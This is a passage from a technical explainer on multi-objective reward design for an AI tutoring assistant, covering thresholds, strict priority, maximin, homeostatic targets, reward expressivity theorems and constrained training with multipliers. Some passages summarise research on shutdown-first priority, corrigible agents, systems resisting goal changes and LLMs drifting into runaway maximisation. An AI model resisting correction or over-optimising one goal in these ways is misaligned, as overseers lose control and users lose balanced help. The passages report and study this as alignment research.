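These results support the whole method over refusal training, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. Safe-completion changed the opening examples as well as the reward, and OpenAI did not report a version that added the scores or set a threshold on safety. The results also provide little evidence about wellbeing. Because a reply needs only one kind of helpfulness, the study assistant could earn full marks by writing the essay, and the user's wellbeing would count mainly when the direct answer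 was unsafe. The graders judged text and did not follow up with any users.

### Thresholds on the other goals

A constraint removes the exchange rate altogether:

maximise the task score, subject to wellbeing ≥ d

With d at 0.6, only Balanced and Cautious qualify, and Balanced is chosen because its task score is higher (0.75 versus 0.40). With d at 0.8, only Cautious qualifies. With d at 0.4, Driven also qualifies and is chosen with a task score of 0.95. The designer now has to justify a minimum level of wellbeing, which is often easier than justifying an exchange rate between wellbeing and essays.

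*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) compares this rule to satisficing, people's habit of pursuing a main aim and settling for "good enough" on the rest. Its method, SITAlign, applies the thresholds while a trained model generates its reply, so a developer can change them without retraining it.

The requirement can also be a rule written in formal logic instead of a number. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) imagine a home-care robot that gets more reward for quickly finishing three jobs: giving a medication reminder, helping with a shower and making a simple breakfast. The quickest order may clash with ordinary expectations, for example that breakfast comes after the shower and that medication comes after breakfast except on fasting days. They write such norms as logical statements, for instance that the robot must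 reach a goal and avoid a hazard with at least a given probability. Their algorithm then looks for the compliant policy with the highest reward. Small changes cannot improve the policy it finds, but a better one may exist.

Thresholds suit requirements that must be met regardless of gains elsewhere. Their weakness is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether an assistant passes. An assistant with a wellbeing score of 0.59 fails and one with 0.60 passes, though no questionnaire could detect the difference, and an assistant gets no extra reward for scoring above 0.60. If the designer sets d at 0.95, no behaviour in the table qualifies, so the rule can't be used to choose one.

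A threshold on an average can also hide harm to individuals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that the standard mathematical version, the constrained Markov decision process, limits the expected value of each secondary score. If half the students score 0.95 and the other half score 0.25, the average is 0.60 and the policy passes a threshold of 0.5. A designer who wants to protect each student has to limit something else, such as the share of students who fall below 0.5.

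### Strict priority

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks the goals by importance. It compares behaviours on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when the first letters match. Driven wins with 0.95 if the task comes first, Cautious wins with 0.90 if wellbeing does, and Pleasing wins with 0.95 if approval does. The table has no ties, so the other two goals never affect the result.

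The main drawback is that a tiny gain on the first goal outweighs a large gain on the second, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* puts it. An assistant that refused to speak to the student would beat Cautious if it scored 0.901 on wellbeing and 0 on the task. When the scores are noisy predictions, such small differences are mostly due to chance.

Strict priority works better when many behaviours satisfy the first goal equally well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) ranks obeying a shutdown instruction above whatever task the system is doing. Most of the time nobody is pressing the switch, so this leaves the system plenty of room to do its task. The same paper shows that strict priority can block a task that always carries some risk of violating the first goal. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot that puts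 "do not kill" strictly first may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, or to drive at all.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five separate scores in strict priority: deference to people, keeping the off-switch available, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task, whose reward is capped. It proves that the higher goals still dominate when the system's estimates contain some error. Learning accurate scores remains difficult, and strict priority makes accuracy more important because a flaw in the top score overrides everything below it.

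A common compromise counts the first goal only up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 on wellbeing, Balanced and Cautious tie because both reach it, and Balanced then wins on its higher task score. With a threshold of 0.95, no behaviour reaches it, so Cautious wins because it comes closest, whereas a plain constraint would rule out every behaviour.

### Favouring the worst-served goal

Maximin judges each behaviour by its lowest score:

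R = min(r₁, r₂, r₃)

The lowest scores are 0.30 for Pleasing, 0.45 for Driven, 0.70 for Balanced and 0.40 for Cautious, so Balanced wins. The rule suits goals that are useless without one another. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher who writes about multi-goal rewards, uses the economists' example of shoes, where extra left shoes are worth almost nothing without matching right ones. A weighted sum treats goals more like two brands of the same shoe, where more of one can make up for less of the other.

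Because maximin ignores every score except the lowest, a behaviour with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.69 would lose to Balanced. A goal that can't be met can also determine the choice. If no reply could raise approval above 0.2, maximin would favour small gains in approval regardless of the other scores. One remedy is to measure how far each score falls short of the best that any behaviour achieves, which is 0.95 for the task, 0.95 for approval and 0.90 for wellbeing, and to choose the behaviour whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 0.60 for Pleasing, 0.45 for Driven, 0.25 for Balanced and 0.55 for Cautious, so Balanced wins. This is the Chebyshev rule, which *SURF* (2026) lists among the widely used methods. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* presents it as a way to keep safety above a mandatory threshold. The formula alone does not guarantee that, because it minimises the largest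 shortfall without setting a minimum for any score.

The result also depends on when the system takes the minimum. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an AND of several rewards as the lowest reward at each step. Suppose the assistant spends an hour on the essay, which earns 1 for the task and 0 for wellbeing, and then an hour coaching, which earns 0 for the task and 1 for wellbeing. The lowest reward is 0 in both hours, so the total is 0. Adding up the rewards for each goal first and then taking the minimum gives 1. Taking the minimum at each step would push the assistant to do a little of both at every moment.

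Concave functions offer a softer version. A function is concave if each further gain adds less than the one before. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, transform each score and then add the results. The function they found most promising is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

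Here 0 marks an acceptable level. A gain of 1 adds 0.69 to the total, while a loss of 1 subtracts 1.72. A gain of 3 adds only 1.39, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. Severe losses therefore dominate the total, as in maximin, but every goal still affects it.

To apply this to the four behaviours, let 0.6 be acceptable and count in tenths, so that a score of 0.45 becomes −1.5. With the weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which made Driven the winner of the plain sum, the totals are

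Driven = 0.6 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−3.48) = 0.21

Balanced = 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.83

Pleasing and Cautious both score below −3. With the same weights, the concave function makes Balanced the winner. But the result depends on the units. If x is measured in whole points, so that 0.45 becomes −0.15, the curve is nearly straight over such small distances and Driven wins again, by 0.15 to 0.12. Smith and colleagues include a scaling factor for each goal in their formula but leave it at 1 in their experiments, so a designer who uses this rule still has to choose its value.

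They give three reasons to prefer a smooth curve to a threshold. The designer may not know where to put the threshold, people's concern for a goal tends to fade gradually rather than stop at a line, and a curve may be closer to how people handle risk. They tested several curves in four gridworlds against a rule that first brings a safety score up to a threshold and then maximises performance. In one world, an agent has to deliver two bottles along a corridor. If it carries both at once, on each square it has a 10% chance of dropping one, and the final evaluation deducts 50 points for every bottle it leaves behind. When dropped bottles broke, agents using the function above learned faster than agents using the threshold. The researchers repeated the 5,000-episode training 100 times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from one very simple task. A plausible explanation is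 that the curve gives some feedback on both goals from the start, while the threshold rule gives none on performance until the safety score is high enough.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations* proposes a similar curve for language models. Each reward has a threshold, and improvements count heavily below it but little above it.

### Target levels instead of maximums

All the rules so far assume that a higher score is never worse. For many human needs that is wrong. A student can get too few reminders to revise, or too many. Biologists call the upkeep of a steady level homeostasis, and a homeostatic goal penalises distance from a target in either direction:

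R = −[w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …]

where x is the current level of something and t is its target. If the target is three reminders a week, then four reminders score −1, none score −9, six also score −9, and ten score −49. Some versions, such as the one in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), instead pay the system for each reduction in its distance from the target.

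Squaring penalises one large miss more than several small ones, so this rule also favours the worst-served goal. Suppose the designer sets targets of 0.8 for the task, 0.7 for approval and 0.8 for wellbeing, because they think approval above 0.7 probably reflects flattery. With equal weights of 1, the penalties are 0.32 for Pleasing, 0.16 for Driven, 0.01 for Balanced and 0.17 for Cautious. This is the only rule here that can take points from Pleasing for too much approval. But it also takes points from Driven for writing an essay that scores above the task target, which makes little sense. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, would reserve targets for needs that have a natural limit and use diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as profit.

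Pihlakas's essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that targets also make a system safer. A system that should make 100 paperclips can stop at 100, whereas a maximiser always has a reason to make one more. Its designers can also change the target later, and the system has less to gain by resisting the change. One objection is that a target limits the result but not the means, so a system that must have exactly 100 paperclips could go to extremes to make sure nobody takes one. The essay replies that extreme effort on one goal would push the system far from its other targets. This safeguard works only if the designer has included a target for whatever the effort would damage.

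The essay describes two further problems. A target that is out of reach will always have the largest penalty and could take up all the system's effort, so someone has to decide when to give up on it. Timing also matters, because an agent that kept food and water perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its day running between them and get too little of both.

Pihlakas built a set of gridworlds, each with a five-by-five open area, to test whether learning systems can handle such goals. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms were trained for about a million steps each, over 100 separate trials, and were then tested on new layouts. The language model GPT-4o-mini played from a text description and learned only from its own history of moves and rewards. A program of handwritten rules showed what score was possible. The table includes the DQN agent, which did best of the trained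 agents on the tasks with targets.

| Task | Random moves | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food at a target level | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink at target levels | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Keep both at target levels and collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

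The systems did nearly perfectly when more was always better, but about as badly as random moves when there was a target. Training and testing on the same layout helped only a little, raising the best single-target score to −72.91. Standard training can therefore fail to find the right behaviour even when the reward describes it correctly and a few handwritten rules are enough to satisfy that reward. The scores are not enough to explain why the agents failed, and GPT-4o-mini had only one trial per task.

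In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on the goals alone, without a map. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each had ten trials of 100 steps per task. At each step, the model saw the current levels and its last reward, then chose how much of each resource to consume. Both models largely succeeded with one target, but with two they often began well and then started to maximise one resource, even though their reward fell. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began to raise its consumption of a resource by 5 units at nearly every step. The resource's level ended almost 11,000 units above the target, although random changes moved it by only a few units at a time. In a later summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that the models sometimes stopped correcting the other resource when it drifted.

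The models also did poorly when given two open-ended goals with diminishing returns, where an even split would have earned the most. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one goal from the eleventh step onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Adding a hint to the instructions about balancing the goals helped a great deal but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose present these trials as examples of how models fail and give no overall failure rates. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are poor evidence about today's systems. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that developers had trained the models on weighted sums, under which putting all effort into one goal is often good enough. They point out that Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant used a weighted sum. The experiments can't confirm this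 suspicion, because they tested finished models and did not compare models trained under different rules.

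## When a single reward number is enough

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms accept one reward number per step. A designer who has chosen a rule for combining the task, approval and wellbeing scores therefore has to find out whether a single ordinary reward can express that rule. If it can, any standard algorithm will work. Otherwise, training has to keep the goals separate, which takes more computation and relies on much less studied methods.

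### The reward hypothesis and its critics

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with Silver, Singh and colleagues, hypothesised further that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its abilities.

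*Reward is enough* makes two main arguments for a single number, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote in *Scalar reward is not enough*. One is that a single number can already represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. The other is that methods built for special cases, such as problems with several goals, rarely generalise, while a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton put the point more bluntly in 2015, when he said after a talk of theirs that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

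The critics reply that a list of rewards is the more general form. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method for lists also handles single rewards, but the reverse isn't true. They add that a weighted sum can't reach a compromise in a dent of the Pareto front, such as Steady in the earlier example, and that strict priority can't be expressed as a single number. Their other main argument is that a system that has learned how its actions affect each goal separately can adapt almost at once when people's priorities shift, whereas a system trained on a total has to learn again.

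Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. A developer could tell a student that a finished essay would have raised the task score by 0.20 but lowered the wellbeing score by 0.25. But a developer can get much of this benefit by recording the separate scores while training on their sum.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what could give rise to intelligence, and Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. Designers face the narrower question of when a single reward number is enough, which has a mathematical answer.

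### What one reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank every policy by its expected returns on the separate goals. They ask when an ordinary reward R(s, a), which depends only on the current state s and action a, can produce the same ranking. They prove that if any such reward exists, then there are fixed weights for which

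R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

also produces it, where Rᵢ is the reward for goal i. One reward can therefore reproduce the rule's ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum.

Other rules, such as maximin, cannot be reduced to a single reward number. Under an ordinary reward, a policy that chooses at random between two behaviours earns the average of what they earn, so it can never beat both. But maximin, which ranks policies by their lowest score, sometimes ranks the random policy above both. Counting only task and wellbeing, the lowest score is 0.45 for Driven, which writes the whole essay, and 0.40 for Cautious, which writes nothing. A policy that acts each way half the time averages 0.675 on both goals, so maximin ranks it above Driven and Cautious.

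Strict priority also fails because a tiny chance of something worse can reverse its ranking. Suppose wellbeing comes first, and two behaviours both score 0.70 on it but score 0.75 and 0.65 on the task. Under strict priority, the one with 0.75 ranks higher. But if that behaviour is replaced by Driven in one conversation in a million, its average wellbeing falls slightly below 0.70 and the other behaviour ranks higher. Under an ordinary reward, the better behaviour would lead by a definite amount, and a small enough chance of something worse could not erase that lead.

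The table gives the exceptions that Skalse and Abate found, which are all cases where the rule has little left to decide.

| Rule | One reward can reproduce the ranking only if |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | all goals that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
| Maximin | one goal always has the lowest score |
| Maximise one goal, with a threshold on another | both goals rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it |
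| Meet as many thresholds as possible | no threshold separates one policy from another |

The theorem doesn't rule out OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, because that product scores each reply, and any score for a single reply is an ordinary reward. The theorem covers rules that combine the goals' expected returns, which can give a different result. For example, if half of a model's replies score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the other half score the reverse, every reply has a product of 0, but the product of the two averages is 0.25.

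Goals about what people remain able to do are also hard to capture in a single reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. Like many penalties on side effects, this instruction concerns what is possible rather than what happens. In any one environment, some ordinary reward expresses it, because a designer could list every state from which return is possible. No single reward expresses it in every environment, so the designer would have to redo the list whenever the environment changed.

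### Ranking every policy or picking the best

Reproducing a whole ranking of policies requires more of a reward than making one policy optimal. If the desired policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward that makes it optimal always exists, because the designer can give 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for any other.

That reward has little practical use, because the designer would already have to know the best policy. Skalse and Abate also point out that training on a complex task usually ends with an imperfect policy, so the reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small map containing a goal and a fire. If the designer specifies only that the quickest route to the goal is best, it is unclear whether walking into the fire is worse than standing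 still.

They also prove that some sets of acceptable policies have no ordinary reward that makes exactly those policies best. A requirement to treat two groups of users alike can define such a set. Suppose an assistant may be frank with both groups or gentle with both, but may not be frank with one and gentle with the other. If the two consistent policies tie for best, frankness and gentleness must earn the same within each group. The inconsistent policies then earn just as much, so the reward doesn't discourage them.

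### A threshold on average wellbeing

For a threshold on an average, even picking the best policy can be impossible with one reward. Suppose the study assistant should maximise its task score while keeping average wellbeing at 0.6 or above. If it has to behave the same way in every conversation, the best choice is Balanced, which plans the essay with the student and scores 0.75 on the task and 0.70 on wellbeing. But it can do better by acting Driven, with scores of 0.95 and 0.45, in 40% of conversations:

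average wellbeing = 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60

average task score = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.83

The table shows what happens if the designer tries to get this mix from a single reward equal to the task score plus a weight times wellbeing.

| Weight on wellbeing | Driven | Balanced | 40/60 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | **1.265** | 1.240 | 1.250 |
| 0.8 | 1.310 | 1.310 | 1.310 |
| 0.9 | 1.355 | **1.380** | 1.370 |

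At a weight of 0.8, every mix of Driven and Balanced earns 1.31. That includes acting Driven all the time, which breaks the constraint, and acting Balanced all the time, which gives up 0.08 on the task. At any other weight, one of the two earns more than the mix, so no weight makes the mix the only best choice.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, every strategy earns the same on average, but only playing each option at random a third of the time gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, only the 40/60 mix remains best if the weight can change in response to what the assistant does. Training methods can make use of this only if they keep adjusting the weight.

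The mix meets the constraint even though two in five students end up with a wellbeing score of 0.45. Any threshold on an average allows this, because higher scores offset lower ones.

How the assistant treats one student can also depend on how the others are doing. Suppose half the students have weeks to spare and score 0.90 on wellbeing whatever the assistant does. It can then act Driven with every hurried student, because average wellbeing is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675. The hurried students fare worse only because the others' scores raise the average. Szepesvári describes the general difference between the two kinds of problem. With an ordinary reward, some policy is best from every starting state, but with constraints the best policy can depend on how often the system starts in each one.

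Szepesvári also objects that random mixes are hard to justify to customers. If chance decides what each visitor to a website sees, the company will struggle to explain or reproduce its decisions. A designer can insist on a policy that never randomises, but then even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem.

### A floor for each conversation

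One reward can express a threshold if it applies to each conversation separately. At the end of a conversation, the assistant receives

reward = task score, if wellbeing is at least 0.6

reward = task score − K, otherwise

where K is the penalty for leaving a student below the floor. With K at 0.5, Driven earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, Balanced earns 0.75, and the 40/60 mix earns 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.63. Balanced now wins outright, and no student in the example falls below the floor.

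Vamplew and colleagues describe problems with this kind of conversion. Because a score can reach the threshold and then drop below it again, the system gets no reward until the episode ends, which slows learning. When outcomes are uncertain, the best next step also depends on the scores so far, so the system has to keep track of them. For example, an assistant that has already harmed a student's understanding may need to coach the student when it could otherwise have written a paragraph. A system trained on one precombined number can also optimise only the average of the results for each episode. This restriction is an advantage for a student's wellbeing, but Vamplew and colleagues object to it because some users need a rule about long-run averages.

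Measurement is a bigger obstacle. The floor requires a wellbeing score for every conversation, and questionnaires are too noisy to provide one. A threshold on an average works with much noisier scores, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of students.

The penalty also brings back an exchange rate, this time between the task score and the risk of harm. If a more ambitious reply adds 0.1 to the task score but has a 5% chance of pushing the student below the floor, the assistant gives it whenever K is below 2, because the expected penalty, 0.05K, is then less than 0.1. The designer still has to decide how much a fall below the floor should count against the task score, but no longer has to do this for every small change in wellbeing.

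### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a goal must be like for a single reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories. They prove that an ordinary reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

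- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a fixed factor, whatever the histories contain.

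The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals can break independence and continuity. In their example, an agent acts twice and chooses L or R each time. The main reward r₁ is 1 for the histories LL and RL and 0 for LR and RR. The second reward r₂ is 1 for RR and −1 for the other three. The agent should maximise average r₁ while keeping average r₂ at 0 or above.

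Option A is an even gamble between RL and RR, and option B is LL. The last two rows of the table show each option mixed equally with RR.

| Option | Average r₁ | Average r₂ | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the constraint. After mixing, both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one containing B is better because its r₁ is higher. The preference reverses even though both options changed in the same way, so independence fails.

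To break continuity, compare A with an even gamble between LR and RR, which just meets the constraint with an r₁ of 0, and with LR alone, which breaks it. The middle option is worse than A and better than LR. But any gamble between A and LR breaks the constraint, however small the chance of LR, and so ranks below the middle option. With no chance of LR, the gamble is simply A, which ranks above it. No gamble is exactly as good as the middle option. (The published example has RR in place of LR alone, but RR meets the constraint, so the argument needs LR.)

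### Whether to give up the constraint or the axiom

One response is that these goals are irrational and designers should avoid them, and another is that the axioms are too strict. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) lean toward the second in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that anyone who writes down a reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. Completeness rules out values that people may be unable to compare, such as happiness and justice, and independence rules out some kinds of caution about risk that seem reasonable.

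Whether violating the independence axiom is a problem depends on what the averages describe. If they describe the wellbeing of different people, the axiom is reasonable. The choice between two ways of treating hurried students shouldn't change because a separate group is doing well, but a threshold on average wellbeing can make it change. The axiom is less convincing if the constraint limits a shared resource, such as the hours that human tutors can spend reviewing conversations. Hours saved on one student are available for another, so it makes sense for the best treatment of one student to depend on the others.

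Continuity is harder to judge. It requires a designer to accept some small enough risk of a bad outcome in return for a gain, and many people would refuse to name such a risk when someone's life is at stake. But a designer who refuses every such trade is left with strict priority, under which a robot may never drive anywhere. The floor for each conversation satisfies continuity as long as K is finite. For an assistant that helps with essays, a large finite K seems better than a rule that refuses every such trade, because it makes the accepted risk explicit and open to challenge.

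### Goals with different time horizons

A weighted sum can itself fail when the goals have different discount factors. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

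| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the agent faces the same table and postpones work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan of the four.

The study assistant could fall into the same pattern, because the student's approval comes immediately while the effects on wellbeing come much later. Each evening, its best plan might be to write the student's essay now and teach from the next day onward.

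Pitis proves that the problem is general. If the goals can have different discount factors, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet three conditions: the combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, preferences about tomorrow stay the same when tomorrow comes, and two options rank equally overall whenever they rank equally on every separate goal.

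The agent can fix this by storing a weight for each goal and multiplying it by that goal's discount factor after each step. After one day of play, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight on work from 1 to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

This makes the first day's preferences override all later ones, which is a drawback if people change their minds. Pitis suggests letting the old weights fade so that newer preferences can take over. A designer can also avoid the problem by using the same discount factor for every goal. That is probably simplest when the designer sets all the horizons anyway, but it doesn't suit a household robot that serves two people when one is more patient than the other.

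## Setting the weights and thresholds and training the system

A weighted sum needs a weight for each goal, and a constraint needs a threshold. A designer with a sensible rule for combining the goals can still end up with a bad study assistant if these numbers are wrong or if training fails to find the policy they describe.

### Choosing weights by hand

Designers usually find weights by trial and error. They guess, train the system, watch what it does and guess again. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works as the requirements add up. Their simulated agent, a stand-in for a character in a video game, had to reach a goal. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, keep off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The reward was

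reward = task reward − w₁ · (not looking) − w₂ · (in lava) − w₃ · (out of energy)

where each term in brackets is 1 while the agent is doing the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

| Requirements | Agents trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | All 7 met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
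| Also keep off lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well |
| Also keep some energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

When the only requirement was to look at a marker, almost any weight worked, because looking hardly interferes with walking to a goal. Avoiding lava interferes much more. If the penalty was too small, the agent ignored the lava, and if it was too large, the agent neglected the goal. The two pairs of weights that worked were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, so the right penalty for lava also depended on the penalty for not looking.

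A finer search might have found weights that work, even though all 343 combinations failed. But each agent took three million steps to train, and a fourth requirement would have raised the number of combinations to 2,401.

### The multiplier method

The designer can instead state the threshold and let training find the weight. This weight is the multiplier, λ. For the study assistant, each round has three steps:

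1. Train the policy on the task score plus λ times the wellbeing score.
2. Measure average wellbeing under the new policy.
3. Update the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (d − average wellbeing))

Here d is the threshold and η is the step size. The multiplier rises while wellbeing is below the threshold and falls while wellbeing is above it. The multiplier never goes below 0, because a negative weight would reward the assistant for harming people.

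Suppose the threshold is 0.6, the step size is 2, the multiplier starts at 0, and in each round the policy settles on the behaviour with the highest total. Only two behaviours ever have the highest total. Driven writes the whole essay (task 0.95, wellbeing 0.45), and Balanced plans it with the student (task 0.75, wellbeing 0.70).

| Round | λ | Driven's total | Balanced's total | Behaviour | Change in λ |
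|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.750 | Driven | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.085 | 0.960 | Driven | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.220 | 1.170 | Driven | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.355 | 1.380 | Balanced | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.265 | 1.240 | Driven | +0.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.400 | 1.450 | Balanced | −0.2 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.310 | 1.310 | Tie | |

The multiplier quickly reaches the right region but doesn't settle there. Whichever way the tie is broken, the assistant enters a five-round cycle in which it acts Driven twice and Balanced three times. Averaged over the cycle, this is the 40/60 mix that best satisfies the constraint. But a developer releases one model, usually the last, and that model is either Driven, which breaks the constraint, or Balanced, which gives up some of the task score. A smaller step size doesn't solve this. With a step size of 0.2, the multiplier takes 27 updates to reach the region and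 then stays between about 0.78 and 0.83, but the assistant still switches between the two behaviours.

Real training changes a policy gradually, so the swings are less abrupt. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) also cap the multiplier and make it change more slowly than the policy. They tested this on six simulated robots that had to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. The table gives torque and then reward for four of the robots.

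| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |

The same fixed penalty worked for the ant, left the half-cheetah with no reward and failed to restrain the swimmer. The multiplier brought all four robots within the limit or close to it without a separate search for each. But it did badly on the walker, which met the limit and earned far more reward with no penalty.

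A requirement that takes a long time to learn can push its multiplier so high that the updates become too large and training breaks down. Roy and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the main goal's weight and all the multipliers so that they add up to 1. But several unmet requirements can then leave the main goal with almost no weight, so the agent stops improving at its task. They therefore propose adding success at the task as another requirement.

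The method also needs a new measurement of wellbeing in every round. If each measurement required a follow-up questionnaire after two or three weeks, the six updates in the example would take three to four months. In practice a developer would have to use a faster proxy, and the threshold would then apply to the proxy.

### Making the last model a good one

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain the oscillation with a simpler problem in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. In its smallest version, one player changes x to raise the product xy, while the other changes y to lower it. The balance point is x = y = 0. If both players move at once with a step size of 0.1, each move multiplies their distance from that point by √1.01, so after 100 moves they are about 1.6 times as far away as when they started. They circle the balance point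 as they move away from it, and the policy and the multiplier can do the same.

An "optimistic" update damps the circling by adjusting the policy and the multiplier to each other's predicted values. The algorithm first predicts where both are heading, then returns to the starting position and takes the real step, using the predictions in place of the current values.

Li and colleagues prove that with this update the last policy converges to the best one that meets the constraints, provided the policy can be any distribution over replies. A neural network can't represent every distribution, so for networks they prove only that the last policy ends up near the best one, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof also assumes that at least one policy exceeds every threshold by some margin.

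Their reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as language model training usually does. This penalty helps because it lets a single model hold a mix. Suppose the starting model acts Driven and Balanced equally often, and the penalty has strength 0.1. For a given λ, the best policy then has

odds of Driven to Balanced = e^((0.20 − 0.25λ) / 0.1)

At λ = 0.96, the odds are about 0.67, or 40 to 60. Without the penalty, every mix scores the same at λ = 0.8, so training doesn't keep the policy at the right one.

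### Constraints in language model training

Two papers from 2023 brought the multiplier method to language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They maximised average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a threshold, so many harmless replies could still offset a few very harmful ones. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues combined several reward models, set a threshold for each, and used multipliers to adjust their weights. They wanted to limit over-optimisation, in which training raises a score so far that it stops reflecting quality.

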